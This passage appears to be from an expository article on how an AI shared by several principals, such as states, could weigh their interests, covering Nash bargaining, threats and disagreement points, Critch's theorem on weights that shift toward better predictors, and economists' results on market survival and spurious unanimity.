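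A treaty over an AI resembles an arbitrated compromise, where the axiom offers some protection. Suppose Alice and Bob are to share $100, each values every dollar equally, and Alice has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $33 and Bob $67, because Bob could have used the whole sum. A principal could exploit the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by drawing up extravagant plans for itself that no one would approve. Alice's opposite trick, proposing options that would be terrible for Bob, fails under both solutions because neither depends on options that leave someone below the disagreement point. On balance this favors Nash's solution for principals who can invent new options, although Bob's loss from a better technology is a real drawback.

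### Dividing $100

Now suppose Alice and Bob could each use the whole $100, and each person's utility is proportional to the money they receive. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum gives everything to whoever has the larger weighted utility per dollar, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. If the two are equal, it is indifferent among all divisions, including $100 for Alice and nothing for Bob, so no weights make it prefer an even split to all other divisions.

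Maximizing a weighted product of their shares divides the money between Alice and Bob. With equal exponents, the AI maximizes m(100 − m), where m is Alice's money, and gives each of them $50. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, it gives Alice $70 and Bob $30. If the good can't be divided, as in Diamond's case, the AI uses the same exponents to choose a lottery that Alice has a 70 percent chance of winning. This is much closer than maximizing a weighted sum to what people want when they ask for an agent that represents both of them.

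Maximizing a product of utilities doesn't always divide money evenly, even with equal exponents. If Bob is cautious about gambles and his utility is the square root of his money, the AI gives Alice $66.67 and Bob $33.33. Bob gets less because his caution makes him easier to satisfy with a small amount.

The implied weights don't show which division the parties agreed on. The weights are equal when each party gets $50, because both gain the same amount. They are also equal when the split is $70 and $30, because 0.7/70 = 0.3/30. Every division corresponds to the same pair of weights, so if a treaty gave the AI only the weights, the AI couldn't determine which division to carry out.

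If the AI ranks options by the product of the principals' utilities, the group no longer has expected-utility preferences. The AI can abandon its own plans if it reapplies the product after each lottery, as in Epstein and Segal's example of health and money.

The principals can avoid most of this drawback by applying the Nash product only once, when they sign, to choose among complete policies. Where the frontier is curved, they can then convert the result into weights, and the AI can maximize an ordinary weighted sum from then on. Where it is straight, they must also write down the division or lottery. But no written policy is complete, so when something unforeseen happens, the AI would have to work out what the principals would have agreed at the start, using the original disagreement point, not a new one.

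Maximizing a product of gains instead of a weighted sum leaves the exponents as free as Harsanyi's weights, because any point on the frontier where both principals gain maximizes the product for some pair of exponents. Each exponent is the principal's weight multiplied by their gain, rescaled so that the two exponents sum to 1. On the quarter circle with a disagreement point of (0, 0), for example, exponents of 0.36 and 0.64 give the pair (0.6, 0.8). But unlike equal weights, equal exponents mean the same thing whatever units the principals use, provided everyone accepts the disagreement point.

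### No natural disagreement point

For Bill and Jack, disagreement meant that each kept his own goods. The outcome is much harder to predict when two states fail to agree on a shared AI. Each might build its own, one might win a race, or they might go to war. The outcome also depends on when they negotiate, because a state that is two years ahead today might be only two months ahead next year.

The sides may not be able to agree on what each would get without a deal. In the quarter-circle example, suppose Alice insists that she would get 0.8 and Bob insists that he would get 0.7. Since 0.8² + 0.7² is 1.13, which is more than 1, no policy gives both of them what they claim, and the negotiation fails even if both were exaggerating. Each still has a reason to exaggerate, because a principal that doesn't gives up part of its share.

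Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, met this problem in a purer form. They imagined the moral theories that one person finds plausible bargaining over what the person should do, with the person's confidence in each theory as its exponent. Moral theories can't walk away from negotiations, so there is no fact about what would happen if they did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several substitutes:

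- The *anti-utopia point*, which gives each party its worst available result.
- The *random dictator point*, which is the expected result of letting one party, drawn at random, decide everything.
- A point fixed from outside, such as the result of doing nothing.

The choice of disagreement point can decide the outcome, even though the parties never end up there. Suppose a shared AI can run program A, worth 1 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob, or program B, worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The anti-utopia point is (0, 0.5), since Bob gets at least 0.5 from either program. Bargaining from there leads to a coin flip between A and B, with expected utilities of 0.5 for Alice and 0.75 for Bob. Letting a randomly drawn party choose gives the same result. But if doing nothing is the disagreement point, the product of the parties' gains is largest at program A, which doubles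 Alice's expected utility to 1 and lowers Bob's to 0.5.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing a probability-weighted sum. The moral theories in their paper have no power over one another, so the case for bargaining is weaker among them than among states. A state can refuse to sign a treaty, and a treaty that ignores what the state would do after refusing may never take effect.

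### Threats

In 1950 Nash assumed that neither side could harm the other without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) dropped that assumption and extended his bargaining theory to include threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point from which the sides then bargain.

On the quarter circle with a disagreement point of (0, 0), Alice and Bob agree on (0.71, 0.71), and Alice's implied weight is 0.50. If Alice acquires a weapon that would reduce Bob's utility to −1 without reducing her own, the disagreement point becomes (0, −1). The agreement then moves to (0.87, 0.50) and Alice's implied weight rises to 0.63, even though she never uses the weapon. If carrying out the threat would also reduce her own utility by 0.5, the agreement is (0.78, 0.62), so she still gains from the threat. If it would reduce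 her utility as much as Bob's, she gains nothing.

In general, a new threat helps Alice if the harm it would do to her, multiplied by her present weight, is less than the harm it would do to Bob, multiplied by his. A principal therefore benefits most from threats that would hurt its rival badly and itself little. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on bargaining theory, points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that if one side can do something that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first side can demand $500. Diffractor warns that such a rule encourages everyone to invent increasingly nasty ways to hurt their opponents, purely to influence negotiations. Two states that expected to bargain this way over an AI would have a reason to build weapons before negotiating.

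Nash's model needs some way to bind the parties to their threats, because rational opponents might otherwise ignore a threat that would hurt the party making it if carried out after talks fail. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, provide a firmer basis for the same solution. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts than in Nash's one-time negotiation. States are in a long relationship of this kind, so the influence of threats is probably not just a quirk of Nash's model.

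Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom behind a related solution, that gaining access to more actions should never leave a party with less. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses, seems to be a counterexample. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can start demanding that they take turns swerving.

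His proposed remedy restricts the disagreement point to an equilibrium, in which each side's fallback is its own best response to the other's. Neither side could then threaten an action it would regret taking if talks broke down. He prefers *correlated equilibria*, in which both sides may condition their actions on a shared random signal, partly because they are much easier to compute. The remedy works against Alice's weapon if using it would leave her even slightly worse off, but if using it makes no difference to her, it may remain one of her best responses.

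Diffractor calls the proposal unsatisfactory for two reasons. There are usually many equilibria, and the parties would have to agree on one. With more than two parties, the value of a coalition also depends on whether the outsiders cooperate or fight among themselves, and the proposal doesn't specify which to assume. One reader argued that an agent free to choose any policy might sincerely commit to a threat that would harm the agent if carried out, because it benefits from having such a policy. The same reader noted that parties could change their own preferences before the talks to get a better equilibrium. Another suggestion was to use what actually happens when bargaining fails, but nobody observes that if the parties agree.

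### Who counts as a party

The list of parties is a third input. A company gains by splitting into subsidiaries under equal exponents, as it does under equal weights. If a company that shares an AI with Bob splits into two parties, the AI maximizes x · x · y, which is the same as giving the company an exponent of 2/3 and Bob 1/3. The agreement shifts in the company's favor, from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.82, 0.58).

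Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this does not happen if the copies divide the original exponent between them, because x^(1/4) · x^(1/4) = x^(1/2). This improves on the earlier idea of a shared weight for *identical* preferences, since the original signatory and its successors can share the exponent even if their preferences change. Someone must still assign the original exponents, for example equally among states or in proportion to their populations.

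Adding a hostile party can leave Nash's rule with no agreement to select. Suppose Carol wants exactly the opposite of whatever Alice wants. Any agreement that is better for Alice than the disagreement point is then worse for Carol, so no agreement benefits all three. A weighted sum still gives an answer in this case. Because each party to a bargain has a veto, the others would do better to leave Carol out. People who can't refuse anything, such as future generations, have no say unless someone names them as parties and invents a disagreement point for them.

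Principals who care about one another are at a disadvantage too. On the same quarter circle, with a disagreement point of (0, 0), suppose x and y now measure how well Alice and Bob do for themselves. Alice cares only about x, but Bob's utility is y + 0.5x because he also cares about her. Maximizing the product of their utilities gives (0.85, 0.53). Alice does better than before and Bob does worse for himself, because the rule counts her success as part of his gain. His full utility is then 0.95. Bob has a reason to hide his concern for Alice, because if he pretends to be selfish, the AI picks (0.71, 0.71), which raises his full utility to 1.06.

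## Weights that move toward principals who predict well

Fixed weights suit principals who agree about the probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that agreement, because the probabilities in every lottery are given. Critch proved in 2017 that principals with different priors can all expect to do better if the AI's weights change as it makes observations. Each principal's weight rises or falls depending on how well its prior predicts those observations compared with the other priors.

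Rational principals may still disagree after talking, because they may have started from different priors. Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot disagree if they have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. (Something is *common knowledge* if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.) *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a common prior as unlikely even between two humans. Critch explained in an interview with Filan (2020) that people's priors come from their genes and culture, and mostly predate any contact with people from elsewhere.

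Developers who might share an AI already disagree about how hard it is to align one with human values. MIRI, the research institute where Critch then worked, noted developers' wide range of beliefs on this question when it announced the result.

### A bet on the color of a cake

In the earlier example of the cake-dividing robot, Alice and Bob each assign a utility of 30 to the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but they now expect different colors. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it will be red and a 10 percent chance that it will be green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. They must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

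If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Critch and Russell compare this with a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, although it is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

The policy is a bet, like the $100 that two people might stake on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, even if neither otherwise cares about the year. Alice and Bob could not both like the bet if they had a common prior. If both put the probability of red at p, Alice would expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p), which add up to 30, so they cannot both exceed 20.

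No robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can carry out this policy. To see why, let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, its color has no bearing on what a slice is worth to anyone. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. The possible cases are:

- If r is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its color, and Alice gets 0.
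- If r is exactly 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could use the color to break the tie, but Alice never gets more than half, so she expects at most 20.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake and each gets 20.
- If r is 2/3 or more, the first two cases apply with Alice and Bob exchanged, so Bob expects at most 20.

Whatever the value of r, at least one of them expects no more than 20, which is worse than the 27 from the bet. Replacing the two priors with their average would not help, because the robot already knows the color when it cuts the cake.

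### One decision problem for each principal

Critch and Russell describe each principal's view of the AI's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of a world that the AI can't see directly. At each step, the AI receives an observation that depends on the world's current state, then acts. The next state depends on the current state and the action.

Alice's decision problem contains four things of her own:

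- the states that she thinks the world could be in;
- her probabilities for the initial state and for how each action changes the state;
- her probabilities for what the AI will observe in each state;
- her utility for every complete sequence of states.

Bob's problem contains his own version of each. The two problems share only the AI's possible actions and observations and the number of steps. One policy can still work in both, because a policy only has to specify an action for every history of observations and actions.

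The model therefore allows for deep disagreements. Suppose the AI runs a mining company for two states. One state's model of the region may include an underground oil field that doesn't exist in the other's. The states can still agree on a policy, such as "drill here if the seismic reading is above 6", because both understand what the reading and the drilling are. A state's utility also doesn't have to be a sum of yearly rewards. It could depend on whether a peace lasts without interruption.

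Each principal calculates a policy's expected utility entirely within its own problem. Every policy yields a pair of expected utilities, as on the quarter circle, but the two now come from different priors.

### The coin flip behind the theorem

The proof turns the problem of serving two principals into that of serving one principal who is unsure how a coin landed. Desai and colleagues give a short version, which follows.

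1. Lotteries between policies still make the region of reachable pairs convex, so each Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1. Here E₁ is Alice's expected utility by her own prior and E₂ is Bob's by his.
2. Now imagine a hidden coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works exactly as Alice believes and the AI earns Alice's utility. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes and the AI earns Bob's utility. The AI never sees the coin.
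3. The AI's expected reward in this imaginary problem is w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, the same quantity as in step 1. A policy that is best for the imaginary problem is therefore Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob, at least if both weights are above zero, and every Pareto-optimal policy is best for the imaginary problem with some coin.
4. In a problem with a single objective, the best policy has a simple property. After any history that could occur, it picks the action with the highest expected reward from then on, given everything the AI has observed.
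5. That expected reward depends on how likely heads now is. Let p₁ be the probability that Alice's prior gave to the observations so far, and p₂ the probability that Bob's gave to them. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of heads and tails are now in the ratio w₁p₁ to w₂p₂.

At each step, the AI must therefore choose the action that maximizes

w₁p₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂p₂ × (Bob's expected utility),

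where each principal's expected utility comes from that principal's own prior, updated on the AI's observations. The w's are the *starting weights*, and w₁p₁ and w₂p₂ are the *current weights*. Only the ratio between the current weights affects the AI's choice, so we can rescale them to sum to 1. The same result holds for any number of principals.

Both probabilities are conditional on the AI's past actions. If the AI drills a well and finds oil, a principal gains weight for having thought oil was likely at that spot, but not for having guessed that the AI would drill there.

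The coin is a fiction, but it helps explain why a principal who predicts accurately gains influence over the AI's goals. Either Alice is right about the facts and her utility counts, or Bob is right and his counts, so evidence for Alice's view of the facts is also evidence that the AI should pursue her goals. Critch notes that this mixes "is" and "ought", which many would regard as a mistake, and that neither principal has to reason this way. Still, he suggests that people who act on a compromise between several outlooks might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

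The shift in weights can also be explained without the coin. When Alice judges a policy in advance, a history she gives a 1 percent chance contributes only 1 percent of its utility to her total. She loses little by giving way to Bob in that history, and if Bob gives it a 50 percent chance, he gains a lot. In return, he can give way to her in histories that she thinks are likely and he doesn't. A policy is Pareto-optimal only when no such trade remains.

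If Alice and Bob have a common prior, p₁ and p₂ are equal after every history and cancel out. The AI then maximizes w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's formula. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things that never affect the AI's observations, but the AI must still use each principal's own beliefs to judge what an action would do for that principal.

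### Both sides expect to gain

The sharp jumps from none to half to all in the cake example are not essential. In the introduction's example of differing priors, an optimistic state put the chance of a bad harvest at 10 percent and a pessimistic state at 40 percent. Here, each state starts with a weight of 0.5, and the AI is assumed to face the same quarter circle of options after either kind of harvest.

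| Harvest | Current weights (optimist, pessimist) | Rescaled to sum to 1 | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.24, 0.97 |
| Good | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.83, 0.55 |

By its own prior, the optimistic state expects 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.83, or about 0.77. The pessimistic state expects 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.55, or about 0.72. Fixed equal weights would give each state 0.71. Each state also expects its share of the weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.56. Each therefore has a reason to sign, although they can't both be right about their shares, which always sum to 1.

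In the cake example, the current weights reproduce the bet. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's rescaled weight is 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20, so she gets all of it. If the cake is green, Bob has the 0.9 weight and gets the whole cake.

Many other starting weights lead to the same policy. Let Alice's starting weight be w. If the cake is red, the current weights are 0.9w and 0.1(1 − w), so the robot gives Alice the whole cake instead of halving it when

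30 × 0.9w > 20 × (0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)).

This simplifies to 11w > 2, so w must be above 2/11. By symmetry, the robot gives Bob the whole of a green cake when w is below 9/11. Any starting weight between 2/11 and 9/11, or roughly 0.18 and 0.82, therefore produces the bet. The same calculation for the other choices gives the full list:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
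|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

At the boundaries the robot is indifferent between the policies on either side.

Disagreement does not always lead to a bet. If half a cake were worth 28 to Alice and 28 to Bob, instead of 20, halving would score 28 whatever the weights, while giving the whole cake to the better predictor would still score 27. The weights would move as before, but the robot would halve the cake. Both would want it to, since 28 for certain is better than an expected 27.

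### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built an agent that follows this rule and tested it in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west toward a goal. They added a second goal and gave the agent two principals, again called Alice and Bob here. Alice wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Bob wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery and that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to a neighboring square it did not choose.

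The agent's best move depends on its position and the current weights. Since the weights can take infinitely many values, the researchers used an approximate method, *point-based value iteration*, to compute plans for a sample of 331 points.

In one run, every move succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. Alice considered each success certain, while Bob gave it a probability of 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, the ratio had grown by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. The agent then turned downward and went to goal 1. The paper does not give the starting weights, so the weights at the turn are unknown. If they started out equal, Alice would have had 86 percent of the weight by then.

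In another run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Alice had given this a probability of zero, so her current weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored her weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If she had allowed a 1 percent chance of slipping on each move, a slip would have divided her weight relative to Bob's by 20, and about 14 successful moves would have made up the loss. Principals whose AI works this way should be very reluctant to assign any outcome a probability of zero.

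The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect as the agent moved, since a principal that expects nothing more from the AI may want to end the cooperation. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's own model and averaged the rewards. On the solid ice, Bob's estimate stayed high until the ninth frame, then dropped sharply. He still believed that the ice was slippery and that the agent had been lucky, but he could see that it was no longer heading for his goal. On the slippery ice, Alice's estimate collapsed after the first slip.

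The experiment confirms that the rule can run on a computer and that its effects can be abrupt, but it is a very small test. The agent always knew its own position, so the only hidden fact was which principal's model was correct. One referee, in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), asked for a more significant application and an environment that the agent could only partly observe. Another pointed out that the work is not really reinforcement learning, despite its title, because the agent plans from models it already has instead of learning by trial and error.

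### What the principals must know and do

The theorem applies to principals who have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's priors. Critch calls the assumption about priors critical, because people normally revise their beliefs when they learn what others think. The principals must still disagree after making these revisions.

Suppose Bob is 90 percent sure the cake is green because he has spoken to the baker. Once Alice learns how confident he is, she should suspect that he knows something, and she may no longer want the bet. Critch suggests that she could give up some of her starting weight in exchange for Bob's information, but the theorem provides no procedure for such a trade. Critch told Filan that the chance to share information and update each other's beliefs was "completely missing from the paper".

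In the same interview, Critch doubted that people who disagree ever have full common knowledge of their disagreement. Two people arguing about whether a loss of privacy would leave users distressed might not notice that they mean different things by "distressed". He raised this as an objection to applying Aumann's theorem to real people, but it is equally an objection to his own model, since two states that assign different probabilities to an "attack" may later find that they were predicting different events.

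The principals must also state their priors honestly. The rule does not in general eliminate cheating, although one of the NIPS referees thought it did, because it gives each principal an interest in supplying a model that explains the observations well. Suppose Alice thinks the cake has a 60 percent chance of being red, Bob thinks it has a 10 percent chance, and their starting weights are equal. If both are honest, a green cake gives them current weights in the ratio 0.4 to 0.9. Giving Bob the whole cake then scores 27 and halving it scores 26, so Bob gets it all. Alice gets all of a red cake, so she expects 0.6 × 30 = 18.

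Suppose Alice claims that the chance of red is only 50 percent. For a green cake, halving then scores 20 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 28, so the robot halves it. Alice still gets the whole of a red cake. By her true beliefs she now expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, a gain of 8, while Bob's expected utility drops from 27 to 18. The lie works because the robot was close to indifferent about the green cake, so a little more weight for Alice changed its decision. Critch's list of open problems includes finding a method that gives principals no incentive to misstate their beliefs or utilities.

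The AI also needs memory, because it would not know the current weights if it forgot its history. When utilities add up over time, it can store only the current weights and each principal's updated probabilities for the state of the world, instead of the full history.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, found that a similar need for memory arises when principals differ only in patience. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they pay $1 million each to expand it, each will earn $6 million in every later year. Alice values money a year from now at 2/3 of its worth today, and Bob at 1/3. Alice wants to expand immediately, and Bob never wants to. The plan with the highest combined value is to wait two years and then expand.

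A shift in weights explains the delay. Each year multiplies the weight on Alice's money by 2/3 and the weight on Bob's by 1/3, so her weight doubles relative to his. Expansion becomes worthwhile once her weight is more than 2.5 times his, which first happens after two years, when it is four times as large. An agent that looked only at the hotel's state would see no difference between the two years of waiting and could not tell when to stop waiting. Expanding with a probability of 1/4 each year is better than expanding at once or never, but its combined value is $13.67 million, compared with $14.11 million for the plan that counts the years.

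If Alice and Bob were perfectly patient, but Alice believed the hotel had a 2/3 chance of surviving each year and Bob believed it had a 1/3 chance, Critch's theorem would give exactly the same weights. Each year the hotel survived, Alice would have predicted better than Bob.

The principals in the theorem also can't change the AI's policy, switch it off or act in the world themselves once it starts. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually continue to exist alongside their agents, and that accounting for this is a separate technical problem. For instance, a state that had lost most of its weight could try to block the AI's sensors or influence what it observes.

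Finally, the model describes ideal reasoners whose beliefs change only in response to observations. But people also change their minds by thinking. A government might realize, without any new evidence, that its epidemic forecast contained an arithmetic mistake. The theorem doesn't allow for such a correction, so the AI would keep measuring the government's accuracy by the faulty forecast. Critch considers this a major shortcoming. The model also treats the AI as clearly separate from its environment, which he thinks is inappropriate for a machine that others could copy or simulate.

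### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem states that a Pareto-optimal policy must follow the rule for *some* pair of starting weights, but it does not determine which pair. The observations don't determine it either, only how the weights move afterward. In the first cake example, every row of the table satisfies the theorem, from the one in which Alice never gets any cake to the one in which Bob never does.

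The old difficulty with units also remains, so equal starting weights mean nothing until the principals have put their utilities on a common scale.

The weights also depend on when the two states sign. With equal starting weights, the pessimistic state has 80 percent of the weight after a bad harvest if they signed before it, but only 50 percent if they sign afterward. A state whose forecasts have recently failed would therefore prefer to start from equal weights today, while its rival would want credit for its record.

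An AI that lacks explicit starting weights may favor someone by accident. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that training on a single user's requests does not teach a language model how to resolve conflicts between several users, so it may favor whoever words a request most assertively.

Equal starting weights do not guarantee that everyone gains from the bet, even on an agreed scale. When Alice put the chance of a red cake at 60 percent and both were honest, equal weights gave her 18 and Bob 27. She would have got 20 if the robot had cut every cake in half, so she might refuse to sign. The principals can fix this by bargaining over the policy and then working out the starting weights it implies.

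For instance, if neither gets any cake unless they agree, Nash's solution gives all of a red cake to Alice. If the cake is green, the robot holds a lottery, halving the cake with a probability of 37.5 percent and otherwise giving it all to Bob. Alice then expects 21 and Bob about 23.6, so both do better than if the cake were always halved. The implied starting weights are 9/17 for Alice and 8/17 for Bob. With these weights the robot is indifferent between halving a green cake and giving it all to Bob, so the agreement must also specify the odds of the lottery.

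## Long-run effects of belief-driven weights and objections to them

The longer a shared AI runs, the less its starting weights matter, because over hundreds of observations a small difference in the accuracy of the principals' predictions can overcome a very large initial advantage in weight. Economists found the same mechanism in markets well before Critch's theorem. They also found that it can eventually leave some people with almost nothing, even though everyone agreed to the arrangement at the start.

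### How the better predictor ends up with everything

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, modeled traders who divide a single good among themselves at each of an endless series of dates. Chance picks one of several states each time, and the traders disagree about the odds. In any Pareto-optimal division, the following product must be the same for all traders at a given date:

λ · βᵗ · p · u′(c).

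Here λ is the trader's starting weight and p is the probability the trader gave to everything that has happened so far. Their product is the current weight from Critch's theorem. The discount factor β is the fraction of its value that utility keeps when it comes one period later, and t is the number of periods so far. The value to the trader of a little more consumption is u′(c), which falls as consumption c rises. If Alice predicts better than Bob, her p grows relative to his. The full products for Alice and Bob can then stay equal only if she consumes more and he consumes less.

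This can happen in a market without anyone calculating weights. Traders buy securities that pay out in the states they consider likely, so wealth flows to whoever assigned the most probability to what occurred. If utility is logarithmic and everyone is equally patient, the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in rival theories would.

Whether a trader lasts depends on what Blume and Easley call the *survival index*,

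log β − D,

where D is the divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. If state s has a true probability of q and the trader gives it r, then D is the sum of q · log(q/r) over all the states. It is zero for correct beliefs and positive for all others. It measures how fast the trader's weight falls, on average, relative to the weight of someone with correct beliefs. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest one *vanishes*, meaning that the trader's consumption shrinks toward zero. Attitudes to risk make no difference. The proof assumes that the total supply stays within fixed bounds and that the value of a little more consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

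Suppose a shared AI records every day whether a warship enters a disputed strait. The true chance is 50 percent, as Alice believes, but Bob believes it is 60 percent. The two are equally patient. A day with a warship multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A day without one multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One day of each kind raises the ratio by about 4 percent, and the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.0204 a day, which is Bob's D.

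If Bob starts with 99 percent of the weight, Alice catches up after ln(99)/0.0204, or about 225 observations on average. After another 225, she has 99 percent, and Bob's utility on the quarter circle is 0.01. If he had started with 90 percent, Alice would have caught up after about 108 observations, so bargaining for the extra 9 points would have delayed her by less than four months.

These figures are averages, and luck matters for a long time. In roughly two cases out of three, the ratio after 225 days would be between 20 to 1 in Bob's favor and 20 to 1 in Alice's. The drift eventually outweighs luck because it grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

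This can happen even if nobody's beliefs are correct. If Alice had believed 60 percent and Bob 70, Alice would still have ended up with everything. The observation also doesn't have to matter to anyone, so a state could lose its influence over a border treaty because it had misjudged how often it rains.

### Principals who learn

Bob is unusually stubborn in this example, since he still puts the chance at 60 percent after a thousand days. Critch's theorem doesn't require this, because a prior covers whole sequences of observations and can allow for changes of mind. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who learn and found that, all else equal, markets favor Bayesian learners whose priors don't rule out the truth. Among those learners, survival depends on the size of the set of possibilities each one started with.

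Suppose Bob initially thinks the chance is equally likely to be 50 or 60 percent. Whatever the AI then observes, Bob will have given it at least half the probability that Alice did, so her weight relative to his can at most double, and he permanently keeps a share.

If Bob instead begins by treating every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, he loses more. After 100 days, half of them with a warship, Alice's weight has grown eightfold relative to his. After 10,000 such days it has grown 80-fold, whereas against the stubborn Bob it would have grown by a factor with 89 digits. It keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. By day 10,000 Bob's forecasts are practically the same as Alice's, but his relative weight is still reduced because, in the early days, she happened to be certain of the right answer while he kept an open mind.

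### Patience

The survival index also contains the discount factor, so a patient principal can outlast a more accurate one. If Alice's discount factor is 0.95 per observation and the stubborn Bob's is above about 0.97, Bob survives and Alice vanishes. Market prices would then settle on his estimate of 60 percent, although the true chance is 50 percent.

Bahmani and colleagues show that patience alone can determine who controls the AI in the long run. In their model, after a finite number of steps, the best policy is the one that the most patient principal prefers. The AI consults the next most patient principal only to break ties. In their example of the jointly owned hotel, Alice outweighs Bob by 1,024 to 1 after ten years. The handover can take much longer if the principals are almost equally patient. In another of their examples, with discount factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes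 762 steps.

This kind of drift is harder to defend than drift that rewards accuracy, because an impatient principal hasn't made any mistake. Bob does get something in return, since the AI delays the expansion for his sake. But when the principal is a state, the people who receive the early benefits may not be the ones who later lose influence. A government facing an election might gladly trade away its successors' say over the AI.

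### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both wanted the bet on the color of the cake, and they would both want many of the policies that drive one person's weight toward zero. Mongin (2015) argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay written in 1997, that such agreement doesn't settle whether to adopt a policy.

Part of the argument is an impossibility theorem that Mongin proved in 1995. Suppose that each member of a group maximizes expected utility according to their own probabilities, and that the members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. Suppose also that the group's preferences must maximize expected utility, with one utility function and one set of probabilities, and must respect unanimous preferences. Under certain technical conditions, the group must copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If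 the group must satisfy the strong Pareto condition, no such group preferences exist.

The theorem does not apply to an AI that follows Critch's rule, because such an AI has no single utility function for outcomes. How much it values giving the cake to Alice depends on the cake's color, even though nobody cares about the color. Critch keeps the requirement to respect unanimous preferences and gives up the ordinary kind of group preference, while Mongin would rather restrict that requirement.

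Mongin's reason is that people can agree on a conclusion on conflicting grounds, which he calls *spurious unanimity*. He imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernizing neighbor. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect a flood of foreign goods and ideas to sweep away their backward way of life. The rest want it because they love that way of life and expect the bridge to make it slightly more convenient. Everyone favors the bridge, but one group will be disappointed. Mongin thinks this agreement gives an outside observer no reason to endorse or oppose the project.

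Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, extend the example. Suppose there are many groups of equal size, each of which will benefit from a project in only one state of the world and is certain that its own state will occur. With ten groups, all of them support the project, even though everyone can work out that nine-tenths of the population will lose.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, put numbers on a deadlier case. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, each expects

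0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1,

so both prefer to fight. Under any belief that they shared, their expected utilities would add up to −4, because one of them gets 1 and the other −5. The duel takes place only because their opposite wishes and their opposite forecasts cancel out.

### Weaker versions of the Pareto condition

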